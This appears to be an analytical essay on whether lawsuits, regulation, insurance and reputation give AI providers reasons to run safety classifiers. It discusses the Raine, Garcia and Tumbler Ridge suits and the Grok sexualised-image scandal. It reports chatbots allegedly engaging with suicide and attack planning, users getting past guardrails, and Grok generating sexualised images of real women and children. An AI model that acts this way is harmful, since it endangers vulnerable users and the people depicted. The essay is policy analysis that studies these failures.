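A company sued for not screening could not rely on showing that its rivals don't screen either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway because a radio was cheap and plainly useful. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a provider that runs its own models, using Anthropic's published figure of 1% for the extra compute that screening needs.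 That figure is weaker evidence against a company that builds on someone else's API and has no access to the model's activations.

Judges rarely ask juries to do this arithmetic, and nobody knows P for a weapons attack. The formula also applies only if the provider owed the victim a duty of care. American courts usually hold that people don't have to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. A provider could therefore avoid liability even if its precautions were inadequate under the formula.

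### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. In the example above, the classifiers leave a one in twenty chance of an attack, or an average of $500 million of harm a year. A provider that screens pays for none of that harm under negligence, but under strict liability it pays whenever the victims can prove a defect. Strict liability therefore gives it a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have known to require.

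In design cases the two kinds of claim are closer than this suggests, because the claimant has to prove the defect. California has two tests for a defect. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, argued their case against OpenAI this way, according to PPC Land. The second test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, much as Hand did. But once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater, which would be difficult for a provider that left out a cheap classifier.

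The chatbot also has to count as a product, not a service or a form of speech. The leading ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had not explained why a language model's words are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her conclusion that the app is a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

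A missing classifier is hard to place under that distinction because the filter is part of the app, but the harm comes from the words it failed to stop. Each party would describe the claim in the way that suits it. Mondaq treats the product question as still open because Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss and the case settled before anyone argued the merits.

### Does Section 230 protect a model's own answers?

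Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law prevents a court from treating an online service as the publisher of information that another person provided, according to the Congressional Research Service. If it covered a model's answers, a provider would face much less legal risk when its classifier missed a harmful one.

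A provider can argue that Section 230 protects it because an answer derives from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. The counterargument is that the model composed the answer, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helped create the content, even in part. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover AI output. Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defence against Garcia, according to Fortune (2025).

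The rulings so far concern related questions. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts two lines of cases from the same federal court in northern California. X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, whereas Meta may lose that protection where its AI tools altered advertisements. So a platform can run classifiers over its users' content without losing Section 230 protection, but it may be liable for what its AI writes. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

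In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the law's main benefit was early dismissal of weak cases. If dismissal comes later, an AI provider will pay more in legal fees and probably have to hand over its classifier logs before it has a chance to win.

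Section 230 does not apply in Germany. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to Glyn Moody on Techdirt's *liability* page. The court reasoned that the summaries were Google's own content.

### What had the classifiers found?

In the Raine case, a classifier detected signs of self-harm, but the system around it allegedly failed. According to the complaint, as described in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), OpenAI's software flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. The software also allegedly missed the risk in a last photograph, which it scored at 0% for self-harm.

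If OpenAI's scores are as well calibrated as the company intends, 23 scores above 90% leave no real doubt. The family complains that, despite these scores, no safeguard ended the conversations or brought in a person. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

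Paying someone $25 an hour to read the 23 messages, at three minutes each, would have cost about $29. But OpenAI would have had to do the same for everyone in a similar state. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. At the same rates, reading one conversation a week for a million people would cost about $65 million a year. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, though many of those people would not want a stranger reading what they wrote.

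Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the family later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before the death. Proving this could help the family win punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness.

In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped Raine's suit with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Raine's father had opposed the grouping. In October lawyers filed four more cases that they expected to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

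The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, has a related suit against OpenAI in federal court over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April a judge refused to pause that case while a state court hears the suit over his mother's death. Neither suit is mainly about staff ignoring a flag.

Garcia's didn't either. She objected to how Character.AI had designed its chatbots, which presented themselves as real people, therapists and lovers. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Liability can push a company to withdraw a risky product from some customers instead of screening it better.

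State governments have sued on different grounds. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, and that the complaints cite guardrails that are easy to get around. For this kind of claim, the states don't have to show that the company had a duty to protect strangers. A provider that advertises its screening therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids if it makes no such claims.

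### Does a flag count against the provider?

When a classifier flags a conversation, it creates a record showing that the provider could have known about the danger. The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, depend on such a record.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Canada killed eight people, most of them children at the local school, and then herself. Complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) allege that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months earlier. According to the complaints, a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police, but company leaders overruled the team. OpenAI closed the account, and she opened another.

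The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who decided not to alert the police, and why. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province, citing whistleblowers, blames Altman and other leaders. The private complaints say Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, made the decision, which OpenAI denies. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police. Altman has publicly apologised for not alerting them.

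Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI in April and about 30 more in September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. OpenAI first argued that Canadian courts should hear the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. An unredacted version of that motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*).

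The argument about duty dates to a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special relationship with its users. Its position has some merit, because a therapist sees a few dozen patients and is trained to assess them, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If OpenAI's classifiers flagged one in 100,000 of those users for violence each week and the company reported them all, police would receive about 7,000 names a week.

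But "credible and imminent" may be a stricter test than the costs justify. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million, which makes eight deaths a loss of about $100 million. Suppose reporting a would-be attacker to the police prevents the attack half the time, and a mistaken report costs $2,000 in police time and distress. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the person will attack is more than about one in 25,000. If mistaken reports sometimes end in violence and cost $50,000 on average, the chance has to be above one in 1,000. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call credible and imminent.

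A classifier's flag can hurt a defendant. In another case against OpenAI, the widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the classifier had raised a flag.

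Courts have discouraged moderation before. In the 1990s, American judges treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what users posted, but they treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which exposed it to libel suits, because it did some moderating. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that penalty. If Section 230 doesn't cover a model's own answers, AI providers could face a similar penalty for screening.

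Screening can increase the damages a provider pays even as it reduces harm, because flags that staff didn't act on can be used as evidence against the provider. Suppose 100 users of an unscreened service each do $1 million of harm. Fault is hard to prove, so the provider pays for only 5% of the harm, or $5 million. With screening, the provider stops 60 of these users, flags 20 but decides not to act, and misses 20. With the flags in evidence, courts make it pay for 30% of the harm in the 20 flagged cases and 5% in the 20 missed ones, or $7 million in total. The provider pays $2 million more, although total harm has fallen from $100 million to $40 million.

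The result reverses if courts are harder on providers that don't screen. In this example, screening is cheaper for the provider if, without it, the provider would have to pay for more than 7% of the harm its service contributes to. Courts in negligence cases consider what a reasonable company would have known, so not knowing about the harm is a weak defense when screening costs 1% of the computing bill.

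An automated score may not count as knowledge. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, discussing a case about false advertising made with Meta's AI tools, think a claimant would probably have to show that the platform knew more than it would learn from a routine review process. By that reasoning, a flag is fairly safe for the provider until an employee opens the conversation. Such a rule would be unfortunate because it would discourage the human review that the Raine family says was missing.

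Screening also produces evidence that a provider can use in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after a series of safer responses, when she said she would switch to another AI model. The law professor Jess Miers argues in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, an argument that a provider without any safeguards can't use.

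The best evidence of how providers behave comes from their handling of child abuse material. American law requires providers to report such material once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. A large provider can be fined up to $850,000 for its first failure to report. A company could avoid the duty by not searching, but Anthropic does search, and sent more than 15,000 reports in six months. It may do so more out of disgust and concern for its reputation than because of the law, and companies may be less willing to search for vaguer dangers such as a user's violent fantasies.

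The knowledge problem therefore seems unlikely to make a large provider switch off its classifiers. It gives the provider a stronger reason to block content automatically, have few people read the results and delete the records early. On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, refused to keep all of the attacker's conversations sealed. Providers' lawyers now know that such records can become public.

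### Which laws ask for screening?

Legislatures can require screening directly and avoid the question of who owed a duty to whom. Six recent laws bear on it:

| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
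| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce illegal content, protect children | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Illegal content from 17 March 2025, children from 25 July 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation for platforms (2025 rate); prison for people who post them | Crimes from 19 May 2025, removal from 19 May 2026 |
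| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots: keep a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | In private suits, $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

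None of the six requires the developer of a large model to run a classifier on every exchange. The EU comes closest. Its code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers a financial incentive to screen.

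The maximum European fine is 3% of annual revenue, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent revenue of $68 billion a year. That is 20 times the $100 million that screening costs in the earlier example, so if dropping the classifiers created a one in 20 chance of the maximum fine each year, the expected fine would cancel the saving. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines only since August and does not appear to have fined a model developer yet.

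SB 53 is weak by the same comparison, because a provider would have to commit 100 violations to owe as much in penalties as it saves in a year by dropping its classifiers. The law also penalizes companies for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Its main effect probably comes from disclosure, because a developer that drops its weapons classifiers must say so publicly or risk a penalty for misleading statements. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way.

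SB 243 has small penalties, but private individuals can enforce it, and it covers harms much closer to those now in court. A company whose chatbot violated the law once for each of 10,000 users would owe at least $10 million. California courts can also presume that a company was negligent if it broke a safety law meant to prevent the injury, so SB 243 could help families such as the Raines in future cases even where damages under the law itself are trivial.

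The British law sets the largest maximum fine as a percentage of revenue, but it doesn't clearly cover every chatbot. Parliament wrote it for services that let users share content or search the web, and a chatbot that allows neither can fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. Ofcom, the regulator, has already used the law against AI image tools. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a "nudification" site £50,000 for having no proper age checks, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexual images that users had made with Grok.

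The Take It Down Act requires the least from a classifier. A platform must act only after a victim complains. It must then remove the reported content and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, for which hash matching is enough. The removal duty covers platforms built around content their users post, so it applies to a social network with an image generator but probably not to an ordinary chatbot.

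### What if the harm is larger than the company?

A company cannot pay more than it has, so if the possible harm exceeds its assets, it ignores the excess when it decides how careful to be. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

For most harms this hardly affects the largest providers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, so it could in principle pay for a $10 billion attack. But a pandemic could cost far more than any provider could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A company worth $965 billion could pay at most 6% of that, and in practice much less, because its value would collapse once people learned of its part in such a disaster.

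Suppose that screening costs $100 million a year and removes a one in 10,000 yearly chance of such a pandemic. It would prevent $1.6 billion of harm a year on average, so the public should want it. But without screening, the company would lose at most $96.5 million a year on average, slightly less than screening costs. For a developer worth $1 billion, the expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so liability gives it almost no reason to screen for pandemics.

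Proving causation is the other obstacle. The victims of a biological attack may never learn who made the weapon, let alone which model helped. Even if they do, they must show that the attack would probably not have happened without that help. In an earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of success with the best commercial model and 4% with an open one. If an attack using the commercial model succeeds, there is a 60% chance that it would have failed with the open one, which is enough to prove causation in an ordinary civil case. If open models improved slightly, giving the attacker a 6% chance, that figure would fall to 40% and the commercial provider would owe nothing.

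In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. Courts can't collect after a catastrophe, so he would have them add punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases where the same failure could have led to a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the uninsurable risk in instalments, while it still had money.

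Suppose someone gets past a provider's safeguards, tries to grow a pathogen and injures only himself and a neighbour, causing $1 million in damage. If one such incident in 1,000 would have become a $16 trillion pandemic, the part of the expected harm that the company could never pay is about $15 billion. A punitive award covering that part would be 15,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damage would be constitutional. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement, though doing so would probably take legislation in many states.

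Punishing near misses also makes the knowledge problem worse. If disclosing the gap in its screening of contractors could have cost Anthropic $15 billion, the company would have had a strong reason to describe the gap more vaguely or stop looking for others. A legislature could reduce penalties for companies that report their own failures, but it would have to set the reduction carefully.

The second proposal is to make AI developers buy insurance. The United States has required nuclear power plants to do the same since 1957. Each site now has to carry $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, all the plants share the bill up to a total of about $16 billion. An AI developer's insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would have a reason to test the developer's safeguards before any harm occurred. If developers also had to share the bill for large accidents, each would have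 a reason to care whether the others screen.

Critics reply that a nuclear insurer can inspect a reactor whose design changes slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. They also object that the limit on nuclear liability is a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that going without insurance would be better. An insurer with $10 billion at risk would probably have asked Anthropic to list every way to access its models, and might have found the contractor gap sooner.

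### Will an insurer charge less for better screening?

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Berkley's wording would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that includes safety classifiers, so a company could lose cover for its classifier's errors.

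Insurers can cope with a large loss at one customer, but they worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers in the same week. Insurance depends on only a few customers having large losses in any given year.

The leading AI developers can buy only limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the losses from an attack that caused $10 billion in damage. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. A company that insures itself this way is not inspected by an outside insurer.

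A few newer insurers look at safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard, which includes adversarial testing and input filtering. It arranges cover of up to $50 million for agents that pass. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a company's model before covering losses from its mistakes. Neither appears to publish how much a given safeguard lowers the premium.

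A modest premium discount could pay for a classifier. Suppose a company has $50 million of cover for a customer-service agent, and the insurer puts the chance of a full loss at 2% a year. The premium has to include $1 million for expected claims. If screening halves that chance, the insurer can take $500,000 off the premium. If the company spends $10 million a year on inference and screening adds 1% to that, the extra computing costs $100,000, so the company would save money even after paying an engineer to maintain the classifier.

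This works for frequent, moderate losses such as a wrong refund or a leaked customer record, because the insurer soon has enough claims to learn which safeguards help. No insurer has paid a claim for a biological attack planned with a chatbot, so insurers have no basis for offering a discount for a weapons classifier.

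## How much does reputation count?

A provider with a bad reputation can lose customers, investors, staff or access to a whole country, even if nobody sues. That risk could give providers a reason to screen for harms that courts and insurers don't make them pay for. The strength of that reason depends on who is judging the provider, because each group notices different mistakes.

### Whose opinion has a price?

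Users mostly notice false alarms. When a filter blocks a student's chemistry question, the student knows at once, and complaints about Fable 5 came from people in the same position. Someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to complain, so pressure from users tends to weaken filters.

Business buyers are more divided. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot worries about offensive answers and leaked records, but its programmers are as annoyed by needless blocks as anyone else.

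Governments mainly react to leaks, and none appears to have suspended a model for blocking too much. A government can stop all sales of a model at once. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both models off the market for 19 days, which amounts to about 5% of a year's sales.

Staff care about their employer's reputation too, and the best researchers can choose where they work. If a good reputation let a provider hire 1,000 researchers for $100,000 a year less each, the provider would save $100 million a year, as much as weapons screening costs in the earlier example. Investors care about all of these groups, since any of them can reduce profits.

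### The images Grok made

The best-documented case of weak filtering is xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and the account would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls both xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress real women and children in photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

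The three New York Times reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. They also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% were sexualised, which implies three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

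Neither method shows whether the person in the picture agreed to it, so the totals probably include some harmless requests. But a third count was similar. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images.

Computing costs can't explain the missing filter. The Times article links to OpenAI's free moderation tool, which was probably the model used to identify sexual images. Even if each check cost a tenth of a cent, checking all 4.4 million images would have cost $4,400. A classifier can't determine consent from the picture alone, but it can detect a request to undress someone in a photo if it is also given the prompt.

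Grok's safety team also had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a report cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. xAI did openly market Grok as edgy, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content.

### Partial fixes and national blocks

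On 8 January, X began by limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. A week later it stopped everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothes. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the company also said Grok would not generate such pictures where they were illegal. Conger and her colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

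Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines followed within days. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. Satter, Wang and Dastin list investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and France, and report that American lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February.

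The problem continued after xAI promised to address it. In June, IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July, xAI sued users who had made sexualised deepfakes, according to the German report *Grok-Skandal* (2026). In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had still been making sexualised images of people even when users said that those people hadn't consented. By then Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, 11 months after the flood of images.

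### What did the scandal cost xAI?

The images seem to have helped business at first. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Grok's share of the chatbot app market had reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier.

Downloads then fell by almost 60% between January and April, according to figures in Social Media Today. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. Most of the other figures come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for that sale, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

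| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Grok's features | About 89 million (end of 2025) | About 117 million (31 March 2026) |
| Paying Grok subscribers | 0.9 million (end of 2025) | 1.9 million (31 March 2026) |
| Downloads of the Grok app | Over 20 million (January 2026) | 8.3 million (April 2026) |
| X's advertising revenue | $443 million (first quarter of 2025) | $343 million (first quarter of 2026) |
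| Revenue of xAI and X together | $727 million (first quarter of 2025) | $818 million (first quarter of 2026) |

The fall in downloads is weak evidence that users punished xAI for the scandal. January was an unusual peak, and some of the people who came to make the images probably lost interest once X restricted image creation. The number of subscribers doubled in the same quarter. A cheaper plan accounts for some of that growth, and X's decision to charge for the feature may also have contributed.

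Advertisers may have reacted differently. SpaceX attributes the $100 million fall in advertising revenue to a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. But Kirkland (2026), in *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*, reports that advertising revenue was still $83 million lower than a year earlier in the second quarter, when SpaceX was crediting the new system with an improvement. The rebuild therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although no evidence links the rest to Grok's images. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $177 million in the first quarter, which more than made up for the lost advertising revenue.

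Investors kept putting in money. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, at the height of the scandal, though most of the investors had presumably committed earlier. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Those shares also covered the rocket business and the Starlink satellite network, so the sum is weak evidence of what investors thought of Grok. The same article describes an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, but there is no public evidence that they left because of the images.

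The clearest costs are legal. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), though only part of that is for complaints about Grok's images. SpaceX also warned investors that regulators could shut it out of some markets, "which has occurred in the past". If even 1% of the reserve is for the images, it is more than 1,000 times the $4,400 that checking them might have cost. Screening would have been well worth the money for xAI, even though its users don't seem to have demanded it.

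### Do business buyers care?

Grok has sold poorly to people who use AI at work. In a Recon Analytics survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174%, or about 450 people, paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. NewsBytes' *Grok AI's Decline* puts the figure for ChatGPT at more than 6% and reports that only 7% of surveyed companies used Grok or planned to.

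These numbers could mean that businesses avoid chatbots with bad reputations, but they fit other explanations equally well, such as Grok being worse at office work or its rivals having better sales teams. In a more useful survey, buyers would choose between pairs of imaginary products that differed in price, ability, false alarms and safety record, and researchers would use those choices to estimate how much buyers value each feature. There appears to be no public survey of this kind about safety classifiers.

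One large purchase suggests that a scandal doesn't hurt sales of everything a company offers. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts SpaceX's AI revenue at $7.6 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the quarter, its payments made up almost half of that revenue. Anthropic, which is known for caution, is a major customer of Grok's owner, presumably because chips are scarce and carry no risk of embarrassing answers.

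### What can a share price show?

xAI had no publicly traded shares in January, so nobody can look up how the market reacted to the images. The nearest substitute is the 7% rise in Anthropic's shares after its November announcement, and it would be convenient if this meant that investors reward caution.

Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day with what the wider market would predict:

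abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. Researchers normally estimate both from 100 or more earlier trading days, and use the same days to learn how much the share moves when nothing happens. Anthropic's shares had traded for six. If a newly listed share typically moves by 5% a day, it will move by 7% or more, up or down, about one day in six.

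Even if the 7% were reliable, it would not isolate the effect of filters. Encryption rumours aside, Amodei's essay also proposed a long list of regulations, as Nolan reports. Investors might have liked the idea of rules that slow Anthropic's competitors, or guessed that a model worth delaying must be very good. Averaging over 50 safeguard announcements would cut the standard error from 5 percentage points to about 0.7, enough to detect a modest effect, but too few AI developers have publicly traded shares to do this yet.

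### What happened at social media companies?

Social networks have had moderation scandals for much longer. Kirkland reports that X's quarterly advertising revenue fell 66%, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, before Musk bought the company, to $367 million four years later. Looser moderation may have contributed, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of Musk's other actions, which included quarrelling publicly with advertisers and changing the company's name.

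Facebook's revenue, by contrast, was 22% higher in the third quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, even though more than 1,000 companies joined an advertising boycott over hate speech that July. Facebook had millions of small advertisers who stayed, and the pandemic was pushing business online.

The study with the strongest design is an experiment, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. The economist George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Weak moderation can therefore raise engagement even if it frightens advertisers, which seems to be roughly what happened with Grok.

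The comparison works for Grok because its images appeared in public, on a site that sells advertising. Most AI providers earn money from subscriptions and API access, and their worst leaks happen in private conversations. Suppose a serious leak would cost a provider $5 billion if the public found out. If the public finds out about only one such leak in 100, the expected loss per leak is $50 million. Reputation is therefore a much better reason to screen for public deepfakes than for private advice about pathogens, where outsiders may learn of the failure only after an attack.

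### Is caution a form of advertising?

Some critics think providers talk about danger because it sells. Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and launched Fable with guardrails two months later. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with people who call this scaremongering as marketing, but argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger and that their safety policies also happen to suit the business. For example, the 30-day retention rule gave Anthropic valuable data, and the hidden limits on Fable hindered competitors. The article also argues that the mission attracts researchers, many of them from OpenAI.

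The usual reply is that a commitment that reduces sales is harder to fake than a warning. Anyone can publish a frightening report, so the report doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Suppose instead that a provider promises to hold back every model until outside testers fail to break its classifiers. If a reputation for safety is worth $200 million, and keeping the promise would cost a careful provider $50 million in delays and a careless one $500 million, only the careful one gains by making the promise and keeping it.

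Anthropic's release pause is costly, but it falls short of this standard because Anthropic itself decides when its classifiers are good enough. The retention rule is a better test of the critics' view. Anthropic said it would not train on the retained data, and Stratechery predicted that it eventually would if customers didn't leave in large numbers. Instead, Anthropic dropped the rule for eligible customers within three months. That counts against the idea that safety was a cover for collecting data, but it also means that a commitment that cost Anthropic sales was short-lived.

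If Anthropic's caution is marketing, it has not persuaded some of the people who follow AI safety most closely. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day trading began.

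Companies also take a risk when they advertise how dangerous their models are. A company that says publicly that its model could be a weapon should be prepared for a government to treat a jailbreak as an emergency, as the American government did in June.

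## When is another layer of screening worth its cost?

A new layer of screening pays when the losses it prevents in an average year exceed the cost of running it, maintaining it and interrupting customers by mistake:

Δp × L > o × B + T × f × v + M

Δp is how much the layer lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. The right-hand side is the total cost. The formula counts all flags as false alarms because nearly every flag from a weapons classifier is a mistake. All the inputs are assumptions, though some are based on a published figure.

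| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| B, yearly inference bill | $10 billion | Plausible for a leading provider |
| o, compute overhead | 1% | Anthropic's January 2026 figure |
| T, exchanges a year | 300 billion | A guess, about 820 million a day |
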